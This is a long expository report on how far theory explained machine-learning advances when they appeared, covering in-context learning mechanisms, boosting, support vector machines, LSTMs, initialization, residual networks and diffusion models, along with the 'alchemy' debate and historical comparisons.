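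Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion weights. Model size made no significant difference. Like the scaling laws for loss, this is a formula fitted to measurements, and nobody has derived its exponents. But a developer can calculate the result before training starts, so the formula meets the prediction criterion for this one circuit.

It does not predict what a model will be able to do. In GPT-3, few-shot performance (accuracy on tasks demonstrated by a few examples in the prompt) rose steeply with model size, but the timing of induction heads does not depend on size. Aoyama and colleagues also leave open whether models that form the heads early end up better at in-context learning. In their experiments, larger batches made the heads form earlier, but the final loss on held-out text improved only up to a batch size of 64 and then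 got worse.

### Gradient descent inside the network

Another explanation is that a transformer trains a small model of its own while it reads the prompt. In 2022, groups led by Ekin Akyürek and Johannes von Oswald showed that attention can carry out gradient descent, or a closely related algorithm, on linear regression problems.

For example, suppose a prompt gives the answer 2 for the inputs (1, 0) and the answer 3 for the inputs (0, 1), and the new inputs are (1, 1). A linear model starts with two weights of zero, and the slopes of its squared errors with respect to those weights are −4 and −6. One step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.5 changes the weights to 2 and 3, so the model predicts 2 + 3 = 5 for the new inputs.

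Attention can get the same answer without adjusting any weights. It takes the dot product of the new inputs with each example's inputs, which gives 1 and 1, then multiplies each example's answer by its dot product and adds the results to get 1 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 5. In general, one gradient step from zero is the same calculation as attention without the softmax, with the examples' inputs as keys, their answers as values and the new inputs as the query. Additional layers can perform further steps.

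The equivalence is exact, but it applies to simplified attention and numerical problems. It shows that a transformer could learn this way. The experiments used networks trained only on regression, so they don't show whether a language model does anything similar with sentences.

### Function vectors

Induction heads copy what followed a token earlier in the prompt, but many prompts require more than copying. Copying cannot complete "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", because "slow" does not appear in the prompt. In 2023 two groups found attention heads whose output seems to summarize the task. Researchers can take this summary, called a function vector, from prompts about opposites and add it to a model's calculations on another prompt. The model then tends to give opposites even if that prompt has no useful examples.

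Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two kinds of head in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. To find function-vector heads, they scrambled the answers in a prompt and replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task. A head scored higher the more this restored the right answer. They then removed the top heads of each kind and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples per prompt.

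Removing function-vector heads hurt accuracy much more than removing induction heads, and the gap widened in larger models. The two groups of heads hardly overlapped, but heads that scored high on one measure tended to score fairly high on the other. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the strongest function-vector heads, models with more than a billion weights lost about as much accuracy as when random heads were removed.

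This contradicts Olsson and colleagues less than it seems, because the two studies measured different things. Yin and Steinhardt also ran the older test, which compares how well a model predicts early and late tokens. On that test, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but their smallest models. The older measure also stayed at about 0.4 for models of very different sizes, while few-shot accuracy rises with size. Predicting later tokens and learning a task from examples are related, but evidence about one does not automatically apply to the other.

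Not all researchers have adopted the correction. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) still cites a study by Crosbie and Shutova, in which removing induction heads hurt performance on many tasks, as confirmation of the older view. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that belong to both groups.

Their own method also favors function-vector heads on tests of few-shot accuracy, because they selected those heads for their effect on answers to few-shot prompts. They reduced this advantage by selecting heads on one set of tasks and testing on another. The experiment is strong evidence about which heads matter, but weaker evidence about how those heads work out the task.

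The order of development suggests a link between the two kinds of head. In one family of models, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many function-vector heads started as induction heads, and the reverse never happened. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. One test would be to prevent induction heads from forming and check whether function-vector heads still appear.

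### Choosing between strategies

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied why a network would learn a general method if it could memorize its training tasks. They trained networks on simple artificial tasks. In one, each sequence records the colors of balls drawn from an urn, and the network must predict the next color.

Suppose a network was trained on only two urns, one with 50% red balls and one with 90%. It now sees 100 balls from a new urn, 60 of them red. A memorizing strategy picks the training urn that fits best, here the first, and predicts red with a probability of 50%. A generalizing strategy uses only the balls from the new urn. It predicts (60 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 60%, where the added 1 and 2 come from initially assuming that any mixture is equally likely.

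Networks trained on few urns behaved like the memorizer, and those trained on many behaved like the generalizer. With an intermediate number, they first generalized and later switched to memorizing. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing eventually gives a lower loss on the training tasks but takes a more complex solution, and training favors simpler solutions until enough evidence accumulates against them. From this they derived a formula with three fitted constants that closely matched the networks' outputs throughout training, without using the weights. It also yielded new predictions, including that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows more than proportionally with the number of tasks.

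This theory makes better predictions than the other theories of in-context learning, but it works because the researchers designed the tasks and knew the distribution they came from, so they could write down both strategies exactly. Nobody has such a description of the tasks implicit in web text.

### One task traced from start to finish

Gao and Gao came closest to a full mechanism in language models people use. They studied prompts like the one with "blim" and "dax", with two labels and up to 12 examples, in three models of 3 to 4 billion weights. They found that these models build a lookup table inside the prompt:

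1. About 20 attention heads in the middle layers copy the class of each sentence, such as "complaint", into the label that follows it. That label token now holds both its own identity and the class it goes with.
2. At the end of the prompt, about 90 heads in the upper layers search for label tokens whose class matches the new sentence, and copy those labels into the answer.
3. About two dozen other heads push against whichever label came last, which offsets a bias toward recent labels.

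The evidence comes from pairs of prompts that differ in one place. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the opposite class made the right answer about 18 times less probable relative to the wrong one, while replacing it with another of the same class changed almost nothing. Gao and Gao then copied internal values from the model's calculation on one prompt into its calculation on the other to locate the step that carried the difference.

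The heads in the second step work like induction heads that match on meaning instead of the exact token. Olsson and colleagues had suggested this looser form of copying, so part of their hypothesis still holds, even though heads that copy literally contribute little to few-shot accuracy. Gao and Gao found no step that resembles gradient descent. The mechanism is still closer to gradient descent than this suggests, because a single gradient step from zero is also a lookup that weights each stored answer by similarity. A further step that corrects the errors of the first would distinguish gradient descent from such a lookup.

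They acknowledge limits to their account. A formula they fitted to the attention of the searching heads correctly predicted behavior with fewer examples but failed on longer prompts, and they do not know why. They did not study instructions, long tasks or prompts with many classes. In-context learning therefore failed the test of mechanism in 2020 and partly passes it in 2026, because there is a nearly complete explanation of how models sort short sentences into two groups but only fragments of one for everything else.

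Many uses of prompts fall outside that range. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) notes that existing accounts describe how a model learns from a prompt in a fixed format. They do not explain when this ability carries over to other formats, or how the number of examples and the wording of the instructions affect how well a model infers the task. Developers still learn these things by trying prompts on a finished model.

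## Which advances were explained before or as they appeared?

Boosting, support vector machines, long short-term memory networks, modern weight initialization, diffusion models and maximal update parametrization all began with a theorem, a derivation or a diagnosed fault, so their inventors had good reason to expect them to work. Residual networks were partly explained when they appeared. Theory usually predicted the direction of the improvement correctly but gave little indication of its size, and most of these methods later behaved in ways their theory did not cover.

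### Boosting

Boosting combines many poor classifiers into a good one. It began as a question about weak learners, algorithms that do only slightly better than guessing, whatever mix of examples they train on. Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant asked whether anyone with a weak learner can always build a strong one, which gets as close to perfect accuracy as desired. Kearns's class project *Thoughts on Hypothesis Boosting* (1988) described the question as "of theoretical interest and possibly of practical importance".

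Kearns showed that the obvious approach, running the weak learner many times on the same data and taking a majority vote, can fail. In his counterexample, 1% of the positive examples are of a rare kind, and the weak learner stops as soon as it gets just over half of the positives right. Nearly every run stops before it has learned to accept the rare kind, so the vote gets those examples wrong no matter how many runs there are. Kearns suggested training each new classifier on examples that earlier ones had misclassified, but could not yet prove that this would work. In 1990 Robert Schapire proved in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* that a weak learner can always be used to build a strong one, and noted that the method might have practical uses.

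It did. In 1995 Yoav Freund and Schapire introduced AdaBoost, which gives more weight to misclassified examples after each round and then takes a weighted vote. If every classifier beats guessing by at least γ on the reweighted examples, then after *T* rounds:

training error ≤ e^(−2γ²*T*)

If each classifier is wrong 40% of the time, γ is 0.1. After 346 rounds the training error is below 0.1%, so a training set of 1,000 examples has no mistakes left.

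The theory of the time implied that further rounds of boosting would cause overfitting, because the combined classifier keeps growing, but often they did not. In one letter-recognition test, boosted decision trees made no training errors after 5 rounds, yet their error on new examples fell from 8.4% at that point to 3.1% after 1,000 rounds. In 1998 Schapire, Freund and two colleagues explained this by the margin, meaning how decisively the vote favors the right answer. Margins can keep growing after the training errors are gone, and they proved a limit on the error on new examples that depends on margins and not on the number of rounds. Leo Breiman then built a variant with larger minimum margins that did worse on new data. In 2006 Lev Reyzin and Schapire found that Breiman's variant had also used more complex trees, which partly restored the case for the margin explanation. Boosting came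 from theory, but the explanation for its resistance to overfitting came later and remained in dispute.

### Support vector machines

Support vector machines came from the theory of generalization that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began developing in Moscow in the 1960s. When many boundaries could separate two classes of training examples, a support vector machine picks the one farthest from the nearest examples on either side. Those nearest examples, called support vectors, determine the boundary's position.

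This leads to a short argument about new data. If we delete an example that is not a support vector and train again, we get the same boundary, which still classifies the deleted example correctly. Only support vectors can therefore be misclassified when left out. If the boundary separates the training examples perfectly, then on average:

error on new data ≤ number of support vectors / number of training examples

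With 40 support vectors among 1,000 examples, we should expect an error of at most about 4%. The formula does not include the number of features, so adding a huge number of them need not cause overfitting. In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik tested this on handwritten digits, using products of up to seven pixels as features. That gave about 10¹⁶ features for 7,300 training examples, yet the error was 4.3%, compared with 12.0% for the pixels alone. A mathematical shortcut, the kernel, let them do this without computing the features individually.

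The theory explains why such a flexible model can generalize, but not which features suit a task. A person has to choose the kernel, and neural networks later did better on images by learning their own features.

### Long short-term memory

*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) turned Hochreiter's 1991 diagnosis of vanishing gradients into a design requirement. In a neuron connected to itself, the gradient is multiplied by the same factor at every step. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.00003 of the gradient, and a factor of 1.1 enlarges it almost 14,000-fold. The factor therefore has to be exactly 1, and the simplest neuron that meets this condition keeps its value from one step to the next.

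Such a neuron is hard to use on its own. The same incoming weight would have to store an important input and ignore everything that follows. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber solved this with gates, which are extra neurons with outputs between 0 and 1. Leaving out two functions that limit the size of the numbers, their design is:

new memory = old memory + input gate × new input

output = output gate × new memory

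If the input gate opens for one word and then closes, the memory holds that word for as long as the network needs it.

They also designed tasks too hard to solve by guessing, because they had found that guessing weights at random solved several established benchmark tasks faster than the published algorithms did. In one of the new tasks, the network had to remember the first symbol of a sequence and reproduce it at the end. Older training methods failed with a gap of 10 steps. The new network succeeded in every trial with a gap of 100, and it handled a gap of 1,000 on a harder task.

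The 1997 long short-term memory (LSTM) network is close to a model case of an advance explained as it appeared. Its inventors identified the problem, derived a solution and predicted which tasks it would solve. But they tested it only on artificial tasks and left real data, such as speech and music, to future work. The 1997 results could not have shown that these networks would work in speech recognition and translation, where Google was using them by 2016. The condition the inventors derived, that the network multiply its old memory by exactly 1, also turned out to be too strict. In 2000 Felix Gers, Schmidhuber and Fred Cummins added a forget gate, which lets the network multiply its old memory by less than 1. Later comparisons found that this gate was one of the most important parts of the design.

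### Weight initialization and maximal update parametrization

Deep networks also need signals of a steady size between layers, and this depends on the random weights they start with. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out how large those weights should be. A neuron's total is a sum of *n* products, each a weight times an input. If the weights and inputs are independent and average zero, the variances multiply within each product and add up across products:

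variance of total = *n* × variance of weights × variance of inputs

The signal keeps its size if *n* times the variance of the weights is 1. The usual recipe at the time made it 1/3, so five layers shrank the variance to 1/243. The same argument applies to the backward pass, but there *n* is the number of neurons in the next layer. When the two layers differ in size, no single value satisfies both conditions, so Glorot and Bengio compromised:

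variance of weights = 2 / (neurons in layer before + neurons in layer after)

For layers of 1,000 and 500 neurons, this is about 0.0013. Training became much faster. In a test on pictures of overlapping shapes, which Fleuret quotes in *Parameter initialization*, a five-layer network started this way had an error rate of 50.5%, compared with 59.5% for a support vector machine.

The earlier formula for setting a network's initial weights assumes that neurons respond almost linearly. A ReLU instead sets about half of its inputs to zero, which halves the signal's variance at each layer. In 2015 Kaiming He and three colleagues at Microsoft concluded that ReLU networks need initial weights with twice the variance. Without this correction, 30 layers would shrink the signal's variance by a factor of about a billion. Their 30-layer network learned with the corrected weights and stalled with the older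 ones, as the calculation implied.

Glorot and Bengio pointed out that their calculation stops being valid once training begins, because the weights are then no longer independent of the signals. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses a theory that also covers training. In a network with one input, *n* hidden neurons and one output, the first training step under the usual settings changes each output weight in proportion to the matching input weight. These changes all push the output in the same direction, so their effect grows with *n*. It is 32 times as large with 8,192 hidden neurons as with 256. Lowering the learning rate everywhere would prevent this, but other layers would then barely learn.

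Maximal update parametrization scales the starting weights and learning rates separately for each kind of layer, so that every layer learns at a similar speed at any width. It also divides the dot products in attention by *d* instead of √*d*. Vaswani and colleagues chose √*d* on the assumption that queries and keys are independent, but training makes them correlated, so their dot products grow in proportion to *d*.

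The theory predicts that the best learning rate should stay the same as a network widens. Between widths of 256 and 8,192, it shifted about tenfold with the usual settings and hardly moved with the new ones. Simon and colleagues describe how this theory lets settings be transferred from small models to large ones. *Tensor Programs V* tuned a version of GPT-3 with 40 million weights and used the resulting settings to train one with 6.7 billion. Tuning took 7% as much computation as the main training run, and the final loss was 1.98, against 2.03 with the original settings. That comparison is imperfect because the two runs handled word positions differently and used different numerical precision. The evidence from other models is clearer. Settings copied in the ordinary way made translation models and BERT diverge, while settings copied with the new method matched or beat the published ones.

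The method does not cover dropout or weight decay, and only experiments support copying settings to deeper networks. For the method to be useful, the large model must share the small one's best settings but perform better. *Tensor Programs V* does not explain why the best settings stabilize at small widths while the loss keeps improving, and nobody else had explained it either.

### Residual networks

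By 2015, better starting weights and batch normalization let networks with dozens of layers train, but adding still more layers made them worse. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, measured this on ImageNet, with and without a change of their own:

| Layers | Error of plain network | Error of residual network |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 27.94% | 27.88% |
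| 34 | 28.54% | 25.03% |

The deeper plain network also did worse on its training data, so overfitting could not explain the results. A 34-layer network can compute anything an 18-layer one can, by copying the 18 layers and having the other 16 pass their input along unchanged. A solution at least as good therefore existed, but gradient descent was failing to find it.

He and colleagues therefore made passing the input along the default. A residual block adds the output of its layers to its input, so that output acts as a correction, and the block can leave the input unchanged by pushing the correction toward zero. Adding the input requires no extra weights, so the comparison in the table is fair and shows that the additions caused the improvement. An ensemble that included 152-layer networks won the 2015 ImageNet competition, with the right answer missing from its top five guesses for 3.57%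 of images.

The mechanism was much less clear. Kaiming He and colleagues doubted that vanishing gradients were to blame, because their plain networks used batch normalization and the gradients had healthy sizes. Training three times as long did not help. They conjectured that deep plain networks learn extremely slowly and left the reason to future work. To support their own explanation, they offered evidence that the corrections were generally small.

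Researchers have since proposed several explanations. In 2016 Andreas Veit and colleagues found that removing one block from a trained residual network did little harm, and argued that such networks behave like a collection of many shallower ones. In 2017 David Balduzzi and colleagues found that slopes in deep plain networks come to resemble random noise, changing wildly with tiny changes in the input, and that the additions reduce this. That would explain how slopes of a healthy size could still be useless for training. De and Smith's later experiments showed that the additions were not enough in very deep networks, which also needed each block's correction to start small. These accounts are compatible, but no experiment has settled how much each contributes.

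### Diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by gradually removing noise. Sohl-Dickstein, Weiss and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics*, took the idea from the physics of systems that change over time, such as a drop of ink spreading through water. They repeatedly added a little noise to each training image until only noise remained, and trained a network to reverse each step. If each step replaces 1% of a pixel's variance with noise, less than 1% of its original value is left after 1,000 steps.

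Adding noise in small steps makes the process easier to reverse. After one large step, many very different images could have produced the result, and describing all the possibilities is hard. If the step is tiny, the possibilities are close together and nearly follow a bell curve, a result known since 1949, so the network only has to estimate the curve's center and spread. Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues concluded that their method could fit any data and still allow exact sampling, which earlier methods struggled to combine.

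Their reasoning was sound, but the first results were modest. On handwritten digits the model scored 317 bits, against 325 (higher is better) for a generative adversarial network, which learns by trying to fool a second network that detects fakes. Excellent images came only in 2020, when Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel trained a network to predict the noise in an image. The theory behind the method attaches a weight to the error at each step, but they found by experiment that ignoring those weights gave much better images. A standard measure of the gap between generated and real images fell from 13.5 to 3.2, although the model gave slightly lower probabilities to real images.

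The theory also implies that a network that learned the reverse process perfectly from a finite set of images could generate only those images, but real networks generate new ones. In 2024 Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli, who co-invented diffusion models in 2015, argued that some networks can do this because they process images in small patches, and so assemble new images from pieces of many old ones. Their formula closely predicted the individual outputs of small networks. Researchers are also still studying the physics, for example in *Stochastic Thermodynamics of Score Matching in Diffusion Models* (2026).

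### What theory could predict

In most of these cases, theory concerned a quantity that people could calculate before running the experiment, such as the variance of a signal or the slope after 100 steps. For such quantities, it could predict size as well as direction. The ReLU correction is a factor of two per layer, and AdaBoost's formula gives a number of rounds. Similarly, the transformer's inventors could count its operations, and they were right about training speed. No theory gave a finished system's accuracy on photographs or speech, because that depends on the data, and nobody has a formula for how hard real photographs are.

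Identifying a specific fault also helped explain an advance, but only if someone had shown that the fault did harm. Hochreiter had shown mathematically that gradients vanish and found networks that failed because of it, and He and colleagues had measured the higher training error of deeper networks. Ioffe and Szegedy designed batch normalization to fix internal covariate shift, but nobody had shown that this shift did harm.

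Sound theory was also a poor guide to which methods would succeed. Support vector machines had stronger theoretical guarantees than the neural networks that overtook them on images, and transformers overtook long short-term memory networks as computing power grew. The theory of diffusion models appeared five years before anyone produced excellent images with them. In 2015, adversarial networks scored better than diffusion models on handwritten digits, but diffusion models later replaced them in most image generators.

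## How often did the explanation come in time, and is machine learning unusual in this?

For five of the 13 advances covered so far, the inventors had a tested explanation of the mechanism when they published. That count is this report's judgment and ranges from four to 12 depending on how strictly one defines "understood". Engineers in other fields have also built things before anyone could explain them, but in some of the commonly cited examples the theory came first.

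### Thirteen advances and four tests

Each cell gives the verdict at publication and, if it has changed, the verdict in 2026. A proof counts as a tested explanation of whatever it covers. The last column gives the years until an explanation of the mechanism passed a test, even if it accounted for only part of the success.

| Advance | Expectation | Attribution | Mechanism | Prediction | Years to a tested explanation |
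|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, 1986 | pass | pass | partial | fail → partial | about 32 |
| AdaBoost, 1995 | pass | pass | pass → partial | pass → partial | 0 |
| Support vector machines, 1995 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Long short-term memory, 1997 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Weight initialization, 2010 | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |
| Dropout, 2012 | pass | partial → pass | fail → partial | fail → partial | 1 |
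| Batch normalization, 2015 | pass | partial → pass | fail → partial | partial → pass | 3 |
| Residual networks, 2015 | pass | pass | partial | partial → pass | 1 |
| Diffusion models, 2015 | partial | partial → pass | pass → partial | partial | 0 |
| Transformer, 2017 | partial | partial | partial | partial | none yet for its lead at scale |
| Scaling laws, 2020 | pass | pass | fail → partial | partial → pass | 5 |
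| In-context learning, 2020 | pass | partial | fail → partial | fail → partial | 2 |
| Maximal update parametrization, 2022 | pass | pass | partial | pass | 0 |

Batch normalization's 2026 passes apply only to residual networks. The figure for backpropagation is the time until someone proved that gradient descent does not get stuck in very wide networks. Researchers have still only partly explained why large trained networks do well on new data.

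Four advances passed all four tests at publication: AdaBoost, support vector machines, long short-term memory and weight initialization. If we look only at mechanism, diffusion models bring the count to five. If a partial explanation is enough, the count is nine. If the inventors only had to state a reason, it is 12, because only the inventors of scaling laws gave none.

Eleven of the 13 breakthroughs pass the test of expectation, because their inventors were looking for roughly the kind of gain they got. Few would pass if the test required inventors to have predicted the size of the gain.

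By 2026, every advance had at least a partial explanation of why it works, but only three had a full one. AdaBoost and diffusion models dropped from full to partial because AdaBoost's theory did not explain its resistance to overfitting, and the theory of diffusion models did not explain how they can produce new images.

Seven advances had no tested explanation of their main success when they were published. It took a median of three years for one to be tested, which can be too long. Most deep learning models already used batch normalization by the time anyone tested the first explanation of why it worked. Several companies also built language models of the wrong size before the scaling laws were corrected in 2022.

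### How selection distorts the count

The 13 advances are not a random sample. Six are famous cases whose explanations are in doubt, and most of the other seven were included because theory played a large part in them. The proportion is therefore weak evidence about machine learning as a whole. Adding unsupervised pre-training and gated layers, which also lacked a tested explanation at first, would change the count to five out of 15.

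All 13 also succeeded, and a list of successes cannot show whether an explanation helps. Suppose researchers propose 1,000 methods, 100 of them with a tested explanation. If one in ten of the explained methods succeeds and one in a hundred of the others, there will be ten explained successes and nine unexplained ones. Explained methods are ten times as likely to succeed in this example, but someone who looks only at the successes will see just that about half had explanations. Nobody has counted the failures, so the real numbers are unknown. Some well-explained methods that lost to neural networks, such as support vector machines, are still famous, but others have presumably been forgotten.

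Knowing how things turned out also distorts judgments of what people could have foreseen. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, Fischhoff (2003) gave students short accounts of real events, such as the war between Britain and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, each with four possible outcomes. Some students read that one of the outcomes had happened, while others learned nothing about how the event ended. All of them then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

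Students who did not know the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. Across the events, reading that an outcome had happened raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read of a British victory gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution from their defeats. In a second experiment, students who tried to answer as if they did not know the ending still overestimated what they would have known.

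The finding is famous, but attempts to replicate it have had mixed results. FORRT's page on these attempts, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists a successful one from 2021 with 890 participants and failed ones from 2024 and 2025.

In Fischhoff's experiment, learning the outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. Suppose someone in 2017 gave the transformer a one in five chance of displacing recurrent networks, or odds of 1 to 4. Doubling the odds makes them 1 to 2, so the same person might now remember giving it a one in three chance. For this reason, documents written before a result are better evidence of what people expected than later recollections. OpenAI's speculation about learning from web pages, published with GPT-2 in 2019, is stronger evidence than what the transformer's inventors said on a stage in 2024. Hindsight also affects the verdicts in the table, because an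 untested explanation, such as the first one for dropout, seems more convincing to someone who knows the method worked.

### What papers say they value

A systematic reading of many papers would be less selective, but the existing studies recorded other things. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, read 100 of the most cited papers from two leading conferences, published in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They went through more than 3,500 sentences and noted every quality presented as desirable. Performance appeared in 96% of the papers, generalization in 89%, building on past work in 88%, quantitative evidence in 85%, efficiency in 84% and novelty in 77%.

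Understanding was not among these six, although some papers justified their projects by a need to understand something, such as networks with many layers. The categories also overlap. For example, the readers marked the sentence "it is worth examining why this combination of priors results in superior performance" as valuing performance. Pairs of readers agreed on 87% of their decisions about individual sentences, but agreed only moderately about which values a whole paper held.

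*Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (Jiang, August and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022, using word lists to detect ten values. One of these combined understanding of phenomena with theoretical grounding. Computer vision abstracts emphasized performance, generalizability and novelty. Understanding became more prominent in fields that combine computing with another subject, such as computational biology. Seven of the ten values became more prominent in AI-related fields, and understanding may have been one of them. Birhane and colleagues had tried automatic labeling and warned that it favors values that are easy to spot.

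Other reviews looked at experimental practice. *NIPS* (2018) checked whether papers compared their methods with baselines and reported uncertainty. *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning* (2019) argues that researchers very rarely state a hypothesis before running an experiment. It proposes that conferences review hypotheses in advance and accept the resulting papers whatever the outcome, which would help prevent hindsight bias by putting predictions on record. None of these studies recorded whether papers tested their explanations, so they cannot replace the judgments in the table.

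Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position*, blames the field's incentives for the neglect of such tests, arguing that researchers either build large systems to top a benchmark or prove theorems about idealized networks. Few ask what we should see in a real network if an idea about its mechanism is right. One exception concerns margins, which also featured in the theory of boosting. Theory predicted that they would keep growing after a network had fitted all its training data, and in 2020 Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li found this in image networks. Diaz-Rodriguez puts AlexNet, residual networks, GPT-3 and Chinchilla in the benchmark group. This is too harsh a judgment of Chinchilla, because its developers derived its advantage from a formula before they trained it.

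### The alchemy dispute

The best-known argument about this began in December 2017, when Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award for a ten-year-old paper. Rahimi said in the acceptance speech that machine learning had become alchemy. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains this as meaning that the field is full of tricks that work well but that people understand poorly, and notes that alchemists also made important practical discoveries.

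Rahimi and Recht clarified the speech a few days later in *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017). By "rigor" they mostly meant better experiments, not more theorems. They wanted researchers to run controlled tests, as a physicist would, instead of trying things until a benchmark score improved. They called "because it worked" a "justification of last resort", but they did not want the field to invent more slowly. They also said that Rahimi had left out a sentence praising batch normalization because of stage fright.

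They also corrected one of their own examples. The speech had used three cases of unstable training to illustrate how fragile the methods were. In one, a change in how the software rounded numbers had turned a setting of the Adam algorithm from 0.999 into 1, which made the program divide by zero. That was an ordinary bug, not evidence about gradient descent. They stood by the other two, where changing the order in which the computer added numbers led training to very different solutions.

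*An Addendum to Alchemy* also suggests that gradient descent works so well because practitioners adjust a network's design until gradient descent or a close relative can train it, and drop the designs that fail. This could be part of the answer to Breiman's question about why backpropagation avoids poor local minima. One test would be to tune network designs for a different training algorithm and see whether that algorithm then does as well.

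Yann LeCun, who had built the digit-reading networks of the 1990s, replied in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS* that the charge of alchemy was insulting and wrong. He agreed that understanding is good but argued that inventing new methods is a separate and equally legitimate goal. He wrote that useful artifacts have "almost always preceded the theoretical understanding", because theorists prefer simple phenomena and take on a complicated one only when it has practical importance.

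LeCun also thought the criticism was dangerous. He argued that researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, despite good evidence that they worked, because nobody could guarantee that training would converge. He compared their preference for methods they could prove things about to looking for lost car keys under a street light because the light is better there. The example of Geman and colleagues supports his account, since in 1992 a sound statistical argument made them too pessimistic about what neural networks could do.

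The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun was defending the use of methods that lack a theory, and Rahimi and Recht were asking for simple experiments on those methods. The noise experiment on batch normalization, published the following year, was the kind of work Rahimi and Recht had in mind. It used a small image dataset and an existing network, so it could be done without first developing a theory of deep learning.

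### Did the telescope, the steam engine and the airplane come first?

LeCun gave five examples of technology that preceded its theory. The dates support some of them better than others.

| Artifact | Theory | Which came first? |
|---|---|---|
| Telescope, 1608 | Johannes Kepler explained how its lenses form an image in 1611 | Artifact, by three years |
| Steam engine, 1712 | Sadi Carnot founded thermodynamics in 1824 | Artifact, by more than a century |
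| Airplane, 1903 | Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski developed the modern theory of lift between 1902 and 1906 | Neither, clearly |
| Radio, 1890s | James Clerk Maxwell's equations of 1865 predicted radio waves; Claude Shannon published information theory in 1948 | Theory for the waves, artifact for the limits on communication |
| Electronic computer, 1940s | Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936 | Theory |

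The steam engine is LeCun's best case, but its inventors had some understanding of what they were doing. In the 1760s James Watt experimented with a model engine and found that most of its steam went into reheating the cylinder, which each stroke cooled again. He added a separate chamber for cooling the steam. This resembles the work on residual networks, whose inventors measured a specific fault and designed a remedy without a full theory.

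The Wright brothers had no adequate theory of lift either, but they took measurements. Their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift that the accepted figures predicted, so they built a wind tunnel and tested some 200 small wings. These tests were much closer to the experiments that Rahimi and Recht asked for than to trial and error.

Radio and the computer are weaker examples. Heinrich Hertz looked for radio waves in the 1880s because Maxwell's theory predicted them. LeCun is right that information theory came after radio, but it explains how much information a channel can carry, and people already knew why radio worked.

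Simon and colleagues also cite the steam engine and the airplane, but for a different reason. They point out that thermodynamics went on to explain far more than engines, and that aerodynamics improved aircraft and helped explain how birds fly. They hope that a theory of deep learning will likewise help explain biological learning.

Doctors used many drugs long before anyone knew how they worked. Aspirin went on sale in 1899, but John Vane did not show until 1971 that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances that contribute to pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have treated mania with lithium since 1949 and still do not agree on how it works. By comparison, a wait of one to five years for a partial explanation is short.

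Two differences make the comparison with drugs less comforting. Controlled trials can show that a drug causes an improvement, so doctors often know that a drug works without knowing how. Ablations are the equivalent in machine learning, but researchers do not always run them. A drug also stays the same, so what doctors learned about aspirin in 1920 still applied in 1960. A language model may be obsolete before anyone has explained it, because, as Nguyen points out, AI researchers keep producing the objects they study, and each generation brings new abilities and new ways to fail.

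Windows on Theory compares machine learning to cryptography before Shannon and before the invention of public-key methods in the 1970s. The comparison is a useful warning because a cipher that worked in practice could fail as soon as a clever opponent examined it. Unexplained methods are riskier when someone is looking for their weaknesses than when no one is.

### Scaling and the need for explanations

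Four of the five advances in the table from before 2012 had a fully tested mechanism at publication, compared with only one of the eight since then, diffusion models. The cases are too few and too selectively chosen to prove a trend, but Nguyen offers a reason to expect one. Improving a system used to mean designing a better algorithm, which required understanding. With deep learning, a method that scales well keeps improving as developers add data and computing power. Developers can forecast that improvement fairly well, while the search for an explanation is slower and may fail.

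Benchmarks strengthen the effect because AI developers can train a system directly against a measure of success, keep what raises the score and repeat. Medical researchers cannot try thousands of variants of a treatment on patients, and traditional engineers rely on theory to guide a design. Nguyen argues that careful testing substitutes for prior understanding in AI, whereas in aeronautics it confirms that a system behaves as expected from theory.

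Nguyen also suggests two reasons why the label of alchemy stuck to deep learning and not to medicine. First, researchers in mature sciences can usually tell which level a question belongs to, such as the atom or the cell. When a neural network does something surprising, the cause may lie in single neurons, the interaction of layers, the training algorithm, the data or a mixture of these. Second, a neural network's parts have no obvious meaning. A list of 4,000 activations has no ready description comparable to a molecule's formula or an electron's mass.

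Nguyen thinks none of this is inevitable. Early AI programs followed explicit rules that people could trace step by step, and statistical methods such as support vector machines came with guarantees. Both were easier to understand than deep learning but less capable in open-ended settings, so later approaches may balance ease of understanding and capability differently.

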